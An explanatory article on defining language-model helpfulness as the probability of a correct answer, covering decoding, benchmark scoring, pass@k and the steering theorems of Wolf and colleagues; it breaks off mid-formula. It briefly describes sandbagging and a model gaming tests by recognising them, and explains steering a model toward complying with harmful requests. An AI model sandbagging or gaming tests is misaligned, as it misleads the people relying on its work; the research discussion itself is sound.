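# Helpfulness as the Probability of a Correct Answer, and Its Limits on Open-Ended Tasks

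## What does it mean to define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Companies sell these models as assistants that answer questions, write code, summarise documents and give advice, and people commonly call an assistant helpful if it does these things well. Researchers often need a definition of helpfulness that they can compute. For instance, someone who alters a model to make it safer will want to measure its usefulness before and after the change. One candidate definition is the probability that the model answers a query correctly. Many studies adopt it without comment when they report a score on a test of knowledge or programming as a sign of how useful a model still is. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues,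 2024) states it as a formula.

### How a model arrives at an answer

The probability in the formula comes from the model. A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It passes the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers (a vector of internal activations) into another. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

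Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These are only probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the answer. It usually picks by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, it would draw the first token about two times in three, and the same prompt could lead to different answers on different runs.

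The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the three tokens above get roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they get 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature goes to zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token and the same prompt gives the same text every time.

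The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If an answer *a* consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, a_N, then

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(a_N | q, a₁, …, a_N₋₁),

where q is the query and the bar means "given". Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make an answer with probability 0.68. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each make one with probability 0.37, even though the model was nearly certain at every step. Any one particular long text is therefore improbable, and when many wordings would do equally well, the quantity of interest is their total.

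The probability of a correct answer depends on the decoding method as well as the model, so a figure quoted for the model alone is incomplete. For example, a model might answer a one-token question by assigning probability 0.4 to the correct token and 0.35 and 0.25 to two wrong ones. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the correct answer 40% of the time, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives it every time. If the first two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, but sampling would still be right 35% of the time.

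### Two tests with an answer key

Wolf and colleagues measured helpfulness on two standard benchmarks, and both recur throughout the literature.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, and the answer key marks exactly one as correct. Wolf and colleagues used the questions in international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The format suits the formula because the answer is a single letter, so one next-token probability is enough. It also gives the score a baseline, since a model that guesses evenly among the four letters has a correct-answer probability of 0.25 on every question.

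HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems in Python. The model receives the opening of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. A computer then runs the program on a set of tests, and the program counts as correct if it passes them all. Two programs can differ in every line and both pass, so a problem may have a very large number of correct answers. The model's probability of answering correctly is the sum of its probabilities of writing each one.

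### The definition and its authors' restriction

Wolf and colleagues needed a measure of helpfulness because they were studying steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Researchers typically find such a vector by comparing the activations that contrasting texts produce, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Adding the vector can make a model better behaved and also worse at everything else, and the paper's theorems concern the rate of that exchange. For the "everything else" the authors write

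helpfulness(model, q) = P(a_correct | q),

the probability that the model outputs the correct answer to the query q. The value lies between 0 and 1. It belongs to one query at a time, and a figure for a whole benchmark is an average over its questions, so it depends on which questions somebody chose to put in.

The paper narrows its idea of helpfulness before giving the formula. It first describes helpfulness broadly, as the model's "ability to produce useful answers to user's queries", and gives knowledge questions, code generation and summarisation as examples. It then considers only queries "where correctness can be defined", so that it can analyse helpfulness mathematically. Knowledge questions and code meet this condition. The paper does not mention summarisation again, and none of its experiments test it.

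Defining helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer excludes requests for which nobody can define a correct answer, and replaces usefulness with correctness for the rest. The paper acknowledges the exclusion but gives no argument for the replacement, which is also an assumption, since an answer can match the key and be of little use to the person who asked.

They suggest that their bounds should remain meaningful for the queries they set aside, since the same mathematics describes how far steering pushes a model away from its original distribution of answers. If the model was good at a task to begin with, a random push should make it worse. That is a reasonable expectation about steering, but it doesn't define helpfulness for summaries, because it assumes the unsteered model was helpful and gives no way to check.

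### Correctness as a score of one or zero

A small piece of algebra shows what kind of quantity the formula is. Let a grader give every possible answer *a* a score s(a). The model's expected score on the query is the average score of its answers, each weighted by how likely the model is to give it:

expected score = Σ P(a | q) × s(a),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now let the grader give 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each of the others. The terms for incorrect answers vanish, the terms for correct answers reduce to their probabilities, and the sum is the correct-answer probability. The definition is therefore an expected score with a very blunt grader.

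The definition depends on the grader having only two marks to give, but they need not be 1 and 0. If the grader gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, a model that answers correctly with probability p would have an expected score of 2p − 1 instead of p, and any two models would still rank in the same order.

In the same paper, Wolf and colleagues define alignment, meaning how well the model conforms to some desired behaviour, as the expected value of a score that is +1 for an aligned answer and −1 for a misaligned one. In an appendix, they extend their alignment theorem to finer scores, first by adding 0 for neutral answers and then by allowing any value between −1 and +1. They do not extend helpfulness in this way, so it still treats each answer as either right or wrong.

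How much can it matter that this definition leaves out degrees of correctness? Suppose two models are asked "At what temperature does ethanol boil?", and the answer key gives 78.4 °C. Each model has some chance of giving the exact figure, of saying "about 80 °C", or of saying 100 °C, the boiling point of water.

| Answer | Probability, model A | Probability, model B | Strict score | Graded score |
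|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.4 °C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| About 80 °C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 100 °C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict score, model A gets 0.6 and model B gets 0.5, so A is the more helpful model. Under the graded score, A gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81 and B gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so B is more helpful. The ranking depends on the value assigned to the middle answer. If that value is s, A scores 0.6 + 0.3s and B scores 0.5 + 0.5s, so B scores higher when s exceeds 0.5.

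Which grader is right depends on what the user needs. Somebody checking a thermometer needs the exact figure, so "about 80" is no use. Somebody who wants to know whether alcohol boils before water would be content with either of the first two answers but badly misled by the third. Using the strict score means assuming that every user needs the exact figure. That assumption is fairly harmless for a multiple-choice exam, since the format has already removed the near misses, but it becomes stronger as the range of acceptable answers widens.

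### What developers mean by the word

Companies that build assistants describe helpfulness quite differently from the formula. In an early and influential paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, does so concisely, asks for more information when it needs it, and redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding. They put giving accurate information under honesty, so in their scheme the probability of a correct answer would belong at least partly to honesty rather than helpfulness.

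Anthropic's present account is in the constitution for its Claude models, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training. Askell is again the main author. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, reject both "naive instruction-following" and pleasing the user as readings of helpfulness. They want the model to look for the response that best meets the needs of the people it is working for, and they list what it should attend to:

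- what the person wants from this exchange, read neither too literally nor too liberally;
- the goal behind the request, such as a program that works as a whole when the person has asked about one bug;
- standards the person would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using;
- the person's right to make their own decisions, including ones the model would advise against;
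- the person's wellbeing over the longer run.

A grader could turn only a little of this into an answer key. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a request for "a word that means happy". "Glad" is correct by any dictionary and would get full marks under strict scoring. But they point out that the person may well want several words to choose from, in which case answering with just one takes the request too literally.

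OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither helpfulness nor correctness is listed by name. Faithfulness to human intent comes closest to helpfulness. OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Correctness is covered less directly, by the expectations that the model be truthful about what it knows and do work that people can rely on.

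OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models that take more consequential actions need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. In a passage of the new text reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally and chasing immediate approval, but equally against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user might later regret an angry email, the model may point this out, but the decision stays with the user.

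These documents are statements of intent from companies with products to sell, and both companies concede that their models do not fully live up to them. The documents also give no procedure for measuring how helpful a given answer was. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about the difficult cases. A researcher who wants to compare two models will find MMLU more useful, but the formula covers only part of what the developers describe.

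### Being able, being willing, and being of use

Correct-answer probability is closest to a measure of ability. Even there it can mix ability with something else, because a model may be able to answer a question and decline to. A refusal is not a correct answer, so it earns the same zero as a mistake. The probability splits accordingly:

P(correct) = P(the model answers) × P(correct, given that it answers).

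A model that answers every question and gets 72% right scores 0.72 for helpfulness. A model that refuses a quarter of the questions and gets 96% of the rest right has the same score. To improve, the first model needs to answer more accurately, while the second mainly needs to refuse less often.

Developers worry a lot about the second sort of failure. Askell and Carlsmith list many ways a model can be needlessly unhelpful, such as refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, or answering a medical or legal question vaguely out of excess caution. They also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. An evaluator can see and count refusals but can't distinguish successful sandbagging from inability.

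Wolf and colleagues deal with willingness mostly through their alignment score, which measures whether a model complies with a harmful instruction or refuses it. They use helpfulness for what they describe as the model's general capabilities. This division is coherent, but their main MMLU measurement doesn't register refusals, because it compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A steered model that had started to refuse harmless questions could therefore keep its full MMLU score. Its HumanEval score would fall, because a refusal is not a working program.

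A model can be both able and willing to answer correctly and still not be useful to the person. An answer that matches the key is correct even if it comes after four paragraphs of warnings, or if the person needed to ask a slightly different question. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who says "edit my code so the tests don't fail". A model could pass the tests by writing code that recognises them and returns the expected outputs, and anyone scoring by those tests would record a success. But the user presumably wanted a program that works, and they think a model that can't produce one should say so.

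The constitution also says that when someone relies on a model for emotional support, the model should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. A reply can do this well or badly, but there is no a_correct whose probability could be measured.

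## How is the probability measured?

When a question has an answer key, P(a_correct | q) is a definite number, but different ways of measuring it can give very different results. If the answer is a single letter, an evaluator can read its probability directly from the model's output. For a sentence, a program or an answer that follows long reasoning, the evaluator usually has to run the model many times and count the correct answers.

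### Three scores from one letter

On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, a model might give the correct letter a probability of 0.30 as the next token and the other three letters a total of 0.20. The remaining 0.50 goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as "The" or "Sure".

The full-vocabulary score is the probability of the correct letter, 0.30. The normalised score uses only the four letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. For accuracy, the evaluator takes the most probable of the four letters and marks it right or wrong. The three wrong letters share 0.20, so the correct letter is the most probable and the question gets full credit.

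The same model scores 0.30, 0.60 or 1 on the same question, depending on the measure. The 0.30 is the chance that a sampled reply opens with the right letter, and the 0.60 is that chance among replies that open with a letter at all. The score of 1 applies when the model may output only a letter and always picks the most likely one. An evaluator could also sample whole replies and record which option each one chooses. The share of correct replies would then lie between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on how the replies that open with "The" or "Sure" continue.

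Wolf and colleagues tried all of these on MMLU. Their main results use the normalised score. In an appendix, they sampled full answers at temperature 1 and reported both the correct answer's probability over the full vocabulary and the accuracy of the answers. They describe the results as similar. Their prompt probably made the scores more alike, because it ended with "The answer is", after which a letter is the natural next token. This leaves less probability for other tokens, so the scores can't differ as much.

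Normalising also makes the score depend on the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions across models trained with increasing amounts of computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct choice had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After normalisation over the listed choices, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring only whether the top choice was correct weakened the relationship further.

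In the example above, if the wrong letters' total probability grew from 0.20 to 0.45, all of it taken from tokens that aren't answer letters, the correct letter would keep its 0.30 but its normalised score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. If a single wrong letter had a probability above 0.30, it would outrank the correct letter and the hit would become a miss.

Average probability and accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives the correct letter a probability of 0.40 on every question and each wrong letter 0.20. Model B gives the correct letter 0.97 on six questions out of ten and 0.01 on the other four. Model A's average correct-answer probability is 0.40 and its accuracy is 100%, while model B's are 0.586 and 60%. A user would get many more correct answers from A under greedy decoding, but more from B under sampling at temperature 1.

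Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the most likely letter the same. If steering lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 and raised each of the other three to 0.20, accuracy would stay the same, but someone sampling from the model would get the correct answer 40% of the time instead of 90%.

### When the first token is not the answer

All scores computed from a single next-token distribution assume that the model's first token is its answer. This was reasonable for early language models. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), models like GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free completions were hard to interpret, so evaluators ranked the options by probability instead. Chat models follow instructions, but they may start with a pleasantry, restate the question or refuse.

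In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable first token differs from the answer it writes. They told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter and recorded the option with the most probable first token. They then let each model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two choices differed on 51.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by the written answers and 34.9% by the first token. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on only 9.0%, and accuracy was 66.3% by the written answers and 65.9% by the first token.

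The two methods can give similar accuracies while choosing different answers to some questions. One of the Mistral models had accuracies of 53.6% and 53.2%, although the methods chose different answers on 10.2% of the questions. A mismatch can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a right one, or one wrong answer into another, and much of this cancels out in the average. The average may be good enough for ranking models, but it doesn't show which questions a model can answer.

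Refusals account for part of the gap. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the subject completely when Wang and colleagues scored its text, while the first-token method still produced answer letters. The first token was also very sensitive to formatting. On a set of opinion-survey questions, the researchers showed Llama2-70b-Chat a sample layout that happened to end in "Answer: C". The first-token method then gave C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

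The mismatch shrank with size, from 51.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. It persists today, partly in a different form. Many current models work through a problem in writing even when the user asks for only the answer.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer from 29 open-weight models. They either asked for the final answer without any working (a requested answer) or wrote the opening of the reply themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens (a forced answer). On two mathematics benchmarks, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens. For the questions where this happened in MATH-500, a competition mathematics set, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time and forced answers 17.7%.

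The gap remains even for strong models. Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, the most accurate model in the study, gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions it received. Explicit instructions to reason step by step raised its requested accuracy by 2.7 points and its forced accuracy by 16.0 points, so forcing the answer had lowered its accuracy by about 13 points. Reading off a letter's probability is the extreme case of a forced answer, since it allows only one token.

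Forcing still has advantages. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asked for the final answer, requested accuracy varied with how much reasoning each wording allowed, while forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings. A forced score is reproducible and suits software that accepts only a label from the model, but it is a poor estimate of the accuracy a chat user gets.

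### Averaging over the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of a correct answer depends on the reasoning. Writing r for one complete stretch of reasoning,

P(correct | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(correct | q, r),

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before the answer. Suppose that on some question the model finds a sound approach 60% of the time, and then answers correctly with probability 0.95. It makes an early slip 30% of the time and then has a probability of 0.10, and 10% of the time it wanders and has a probability of 0.50. The overall figure is 0.57 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.65. A researcher who looked at just one run would most likely see 0.95 or 0.10, and neither is the model's correct-answer probability.

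Reading the letter probabilities before the model reasons doesn't give 0.65 either. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the event that the next token is a given letter from the event that the model writes a rationale followed by that letter. The probability of one doesn't determine the probability of the other. If the prompt tells the model to think step by step but the evaluator scores the letters at the very next position, the score measures the probability of an immediate answer, which the prompt discouraged.

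The probability of the first token can be a poor guide to whether the answer will be correct. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on a single first token, yet it reached the correct answer almost as often when the researchers forced it to start with a less likely one. In the same study, however, a base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% after the most likely first token to 55.3% after the twentieth most likely.

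An evaluator can still use letter probabilities after a model has written some reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupts a model after each step, forces it to complete the answer and records the most probable option, which shows when the choice last changes. Measuring the letter probabilities at the end of the reasoning gives P(correct | q, r) for that run, and averaging over many runs estimates the full sum over r.

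Commercial models often don't provide the token probabilities needed to measure this directly. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, could obtain the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but no token probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. Switching reasoning off is also becoming less feasible. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow it. Evaluators must then estimate the probability by sampling complete answers and counting how many are correct.

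Counting brings sampling error. If the true probability is p and the evaluator draws n independent answers, the share of correct ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the probability of a correct answer is 0.65, the standard error of the estimate is 0.15 for 10 answers, 0.048 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The true value lies within about two standard errors of the estimate roughly 95% of the time, so an estimate of 0.65 from ten answers to one question leaves a range of about 0.35 to 0.95. Anthropic drew ten answers per question in its steering experiments.

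A benchmark average is steadier, because errors on different questions partly cancel. If an evaluator takes ten answers to each of 200 questions, the standard error from sampling answers is at most 0.011. But the questions are also a sample of the ones someone could have asked, and taking more answers to the same questions doesn't reduce the error from choosing those questions. Wolf and colleagues averaged over 100 questions at a time. If those questions are meant to represent a wider field such as international law, the standard error could be as large as 0.05.

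Comparing a model before and after a change is easier if the evaluator uses the same questions both times. Suppose accuracy on 2,000 questions is about 70%. This figure has a standard error of about 1 point. If the change altered the marks on only 4% of the questions, with about as many gains as losses, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 points.

### Free-text answers and competing wordings

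A free-text answer, like a program, can be correct in many different wordings, and the definition adds up their probabilities:

P(correct | q) = Σ P(a | q), for every wording a that counts as correct.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the error that arises when an evaluator counts only one wording of a correct answer instead of adding up the probabilities of all of them. Its example is the question of which North American nation has the most people. Suppose a model gives "United States" 0.45, "USA" 0.25, "United States of America" 0.15 and "Canada" 0.05. Its probability of answering correctly is at least 0.85, but an evaluator whose answer key contained only "USA" would record 0.25.

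The problem can also reverse a multiple-choice result if the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answers' full text rather than their letters. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigned more probability to "USA", the right answer. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it assigned more to "Canada", because hardly anyone writes that form. In another example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". Most of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list.

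Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:" with no question before it. This favours options that the question makes more likely and stops penalising rare words. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions. On another set of science questions, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The adjusted number is a ratio that can exceed 1, so although it may help to pick an option, it no longer measures how often the model would answer correctly.

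*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which an evaluator can ignore the probability on strings outside the list. If that probability totals less than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it can't change which option wins. With "USA" at 0.25 and "Canada" at 0.05, the gap is 0.20 and the strings outside the list hold 0.70, so reassignment could change the winner. "USA" may still be the right winner, since most of the missing probability in this case belongs to the United States anyway.

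Models also divide their probability unevenly between correct answers that differ in content. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave models lists with two or more correct choices and found that the most likely correct choice got, on average, 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than the least likely one. Some correct choices were more relevant than others, but the paper concludes that relevance alone doesn't explain a gap this large. An evaluator who recorded the probability of only one correct choice could therefore get very different results depending on which one they recorded.

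Sampling avoids the need to list the wordings. The evaluator draws complete answers, a grader accepts or rejects each one, and the share accepted estimates the total probability of a correct answer. The same standard error applies. The hard part is then grading, because a correct answer may take an unexpected form. Ariel and colleagues scored answers by a strict rule that required a particular format and by a looser rule based only on content. Human raters confirmed that 98.1% of the answers that failed the strict rule but passed the looser one were correct. For long texts, it becomes unclear what would count as a complete set of correct wordings.

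### Programs and pass@k

Programs are free-text answers that tests can grade automatically. The share of sampled programs that pass the tests is an estimate of p, the model's probability of answering the problem correctly.

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If each program passes independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A simple estimate replaces p with c/n, where c is the number of programs that pass out of n sampled. This estimate is too low on average when k > 1, because random error in c/n raises the average value of (1 − c/n)^k.

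Chen and colleagues avoided the distortion in their HumanEval paper. Imagine choosing k of the n programs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items one can pick from n. The programs that fail number n − c, so C(n − c, k) of those sets contain nothing but failures. The share of sets with at least one passing program is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

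This estimator is right on average because every set of k programs is a fair sample of k draws from the model. Each set has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, and averaging over all the sets keeps that expected value while using every program.

Suppose 5 of 20 programs pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, the share of successes. For k = 5, it gives 1 − 3,003/15,504 = 0.81, while the cruder method gives 0.76.

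By the same reasoning, the estimated probability that all k programs pass is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For two programs this is 10/190, or about 0.05. The same twenty results can therefore produce the figures 0.25, 0.81 and 0.05, and a reader shown only one of them would form a very different idea of the model than a reader shown another.

Pass@1 is the chance of success for someone who asks for a program once and uses the result, in this case 25%. It also matches the definition of helpfulness. The 81% for pass@5 applies only to users who can tell a good program from a bad one, for example by running all five candidates through existing tests. Coding agents often work this way, so pass@5 is realistic, but it measures the model together with a checker. The chance that every program passes matters to someone who will rely on the model repeatedly for the same job without anyone checking the results.

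A benchmark average can hide which of these situations a user faces. The table compares two hypothetical models. One always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, and the other has a 50% chance of solving each problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | All five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the problems, never the others | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every problem half the time | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

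The two models are equally helpful by the definition. A user can learn which problems to bring to the first model, and retrying is a waste of time. The second model's individual answers are unreliable, but retrying nearly always works if the user can check the result.

### How recent steering papers score MMLU

Papers on steering commonly include a short test, often MMLU, to show that the method hasn't damaged the model's general abilities. Two papers from 2026 use the version that takes the least compute, ranking the answer options by probability and recording accuracy without having the model write an answer.

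In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steer a model through small trained changes to its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. To check capability, they used a standard evaluation program from the research group EleutherAI that compares the log-likelihoods of the listed answers. They ran the full MMLU test set with the models' chat formatting disabled and the Qwen3 models' thinking mode turned off. Across seven models, steering changed MMLU accuracy by between −0.71 and +0.89 points.

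This is fair evidence that steering preserved the ranking of the options. It is weak evidence about the answers that the steered models would write, because the test involved no writing and excluded the reasoning that a user of Qwen3 could have had. The paper's main experiments judge the steered models on text they generate, so they measure different behaviour from the capability test. Accuracy also depends heavily on the format. Showing the smallest unsteered model two example questions with answers raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 46.8%, about seven times the largest effect of steering.

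Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steer models along directions that correspond to moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. They ran each model once per question on a fixed sample of 2,000 MMLU questions, normalised the probabilities over the letters A to D and counted the most probable letter as the answer. At the steering strengths used in their main experiments, none of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 points of accuracy. They reported only accuracy, not the probabilities, so their results wouldn't show a loss of confidence too small to change the top letter.

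One of the paper's baselines shows that this procedure can fail badly. Before any steering, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 26.45%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The base version of the same model, which has had no training as an assistant, scored 76.25% in a companion table. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. Instruction training is very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge. The chat version may have put its probability on openings other than a letter, leaving the order of the four letters close to random, though a mistake in the prompt format would look the same. In either case, its score under steering is uninformative, because accuracy already near chance can hardly fall further.

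The same two tables also give different scores for unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 62.90% in one and 65.20% in the other, although the paper describes a single fixed set of questions. Yu and colleagues do not explain the 2.3-point gap, which is larger than any loss they report for the 11 models at those steering strengths.

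## What does the definition show about steering a model?

Wolf and colleagues defined helpfulness as a probability so that they could prove things about it. They derived a lower bound on how aligned a steered model is and an upper bound on how helpful it is, then measured both quantities on Llama models. They conclude that alignment rises linearly with the strength of steering while helpfulness falls quadratically, so a small amount of steering improves behaviour with little loss of helpfulness. Their experiments support this conclusion reasonably well, but their theorems support less of it than the paper suggests.

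### Building a steering vector

Wolf and colleagues wanted to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a collection of prompts for attacking models' safeguards, and ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They put each instruction into the same frame ("Request: Can you …?") and paired harmful instructions with ordinary ones. For each pair, they recorded the model's activation vectors at every layer and subtracted one instruction's vectors from the other's.

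With 128 pairs, this gives 128 difference vectors d per layer. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences are largest, which is the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v · d)². This v is the steering vector for that layer.

For racism, the researchers used stereotyped statements from the StereoSet dataset, each followed by a reply that either rejected it as false and racist or endorsed it. For harmlessness, they used a different contrast for the base model, comparing good and bad responses to harmful requests. The base model complies with harmful and ordinary requests alike, so comparing the requests doesn't produce a direction for refusing.

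Steering adds the vector to the activations h at each chosen layer *l* while the model runs:

h⁽ˡ⁾ ← h⁽ˡ⁾ + r·v⁽ˡ⁾.

The number r is the steering strength, which is the same at every steered layer. A negative r steers the model in the opposite direction. The racism vectors were added to 20 layers and the harmfulness vectors to nine.

By the last layer, all these additions have produced some total change δ in the activations. A token's logit is the product of the last layer's activations with that token's row u of the output matrix, so steering changes the logit of token i by uᵢ · δ. After softmax, the steered probability is

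P_r(i | q) = P₀(i | q) × exp(uᵢ · δ) / Σⱼ P₀(j | q) × exp(uⱼ · δ),

where P₀ is the probability without steering. Steering therefore multiplies each token's old probability by a factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. Both proofs start from this formula. Both also assume that the length of δ is λr, where λ is a constant for the query. In the researchers' measurements the change grew roughly in proportion to r as long as r was small.

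### The bound on alignment

Alignment is again the expected score, here called B, with +1 for an aligned answer and −1 for a misaligned one. The theorem states that

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀),

where B₀ is the expected score without steering. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse, so at r = 0 the right-hand side is simply B₀.

The remaining symbol, Δ, comes from the theorem's main assumption. It supposes that the direction of δ separates aligned from misaligned answers, each a single token, with a margin of Δ. For every aligned token i and every misaligned token j,

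(uᵢ − uⱼ) · δ/|δ| > Δ.

Given this, steering raises the logit of each aligned token over each misaligned one by more than Δλr. The odds of an aligned answer, P₊/P₋, then grow by a factor of more than exp(Δλr). The expected score depends only on these odds, because

B = (P₊ − P₋) / (P₊ + P₋) = tanh(½ ln(P₊/P₋)),

and putting in the new odds gives B(r) > tanh(½Δλr + arctanh B₀).

The corrected bound has half the slope of the published one. The paper's proof ends with the same factor of ½, but the theorem omits it and is false without it. Suppose a model gives an aligned answer with probability 0.25, so that B₀ = −0.5, and that Δλr = 1. By the published bound, the expected score should be at least 0.42. But if every aligned token gains barely more than one logit on the misaligned ones, the probability of an aligned answer rises only to about 0.48, and the expected score is −0.05. The corrected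 bound is still S-shaped, so the theorem's general conclusion still holds.

Near r = 0, the corrected curve is close to a straight line with slope ½Δλ(1 − B₀²). If B₀ is −0.5, then 1 − B₀² is 0.75. If B₀ is −0.99, it is only 0.02, so a model that almost always misbehaves will hardly respond until the steering is fairly strong.

As the steering strength r increases, the bound approaches +1. Wolf and colleagues take this to mean that strong enough steering guarantees an aligned answer to any prompt, including one written to provoke a bad answer. For an answer of N tokens, the required strength grows only with the logarithm of N, but the separation must hold at every token.

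The guarantee depends on the assumption, and the evidence for the assumption is thin. The researchers plotted the distance between the average aligned token and the average misaligned token for three harmful instructions per model, but the theorem requires a margin between every such pair of tokens. They also picked the tokens by taking the 40 most likely with steering on and the 40 most likely with it off. Steering will naturally favour the first group, because they chose those tokens for being likely under steering.

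An appendix relaxes the assumption by allowing some misaligned tokens to fall on the wrong side. In this more realistic case, the theorem holds only up to a certain steering strength, because stronger steering might amplify those tokens. Increasing the strength therefore no longer guarantees an aligned answer.

### The bound on helpfulness

There is no obvious reason why a vector for harmlessness should favour the right answer to a question about medical genetics, or a wrong one. Wolf and colleagues therefore assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest answers. Formally, for the T most probable tokens, the quantities uᵢ · δ/|δ| are random draws from one continuous distribution with variance σ². The theorem then states that, with probability 1 − 2/T,

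P_r(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)).

Here P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and λ and r are as before. The other symbols describe the noise and the wrong answers:

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise for a change δ of length 1;
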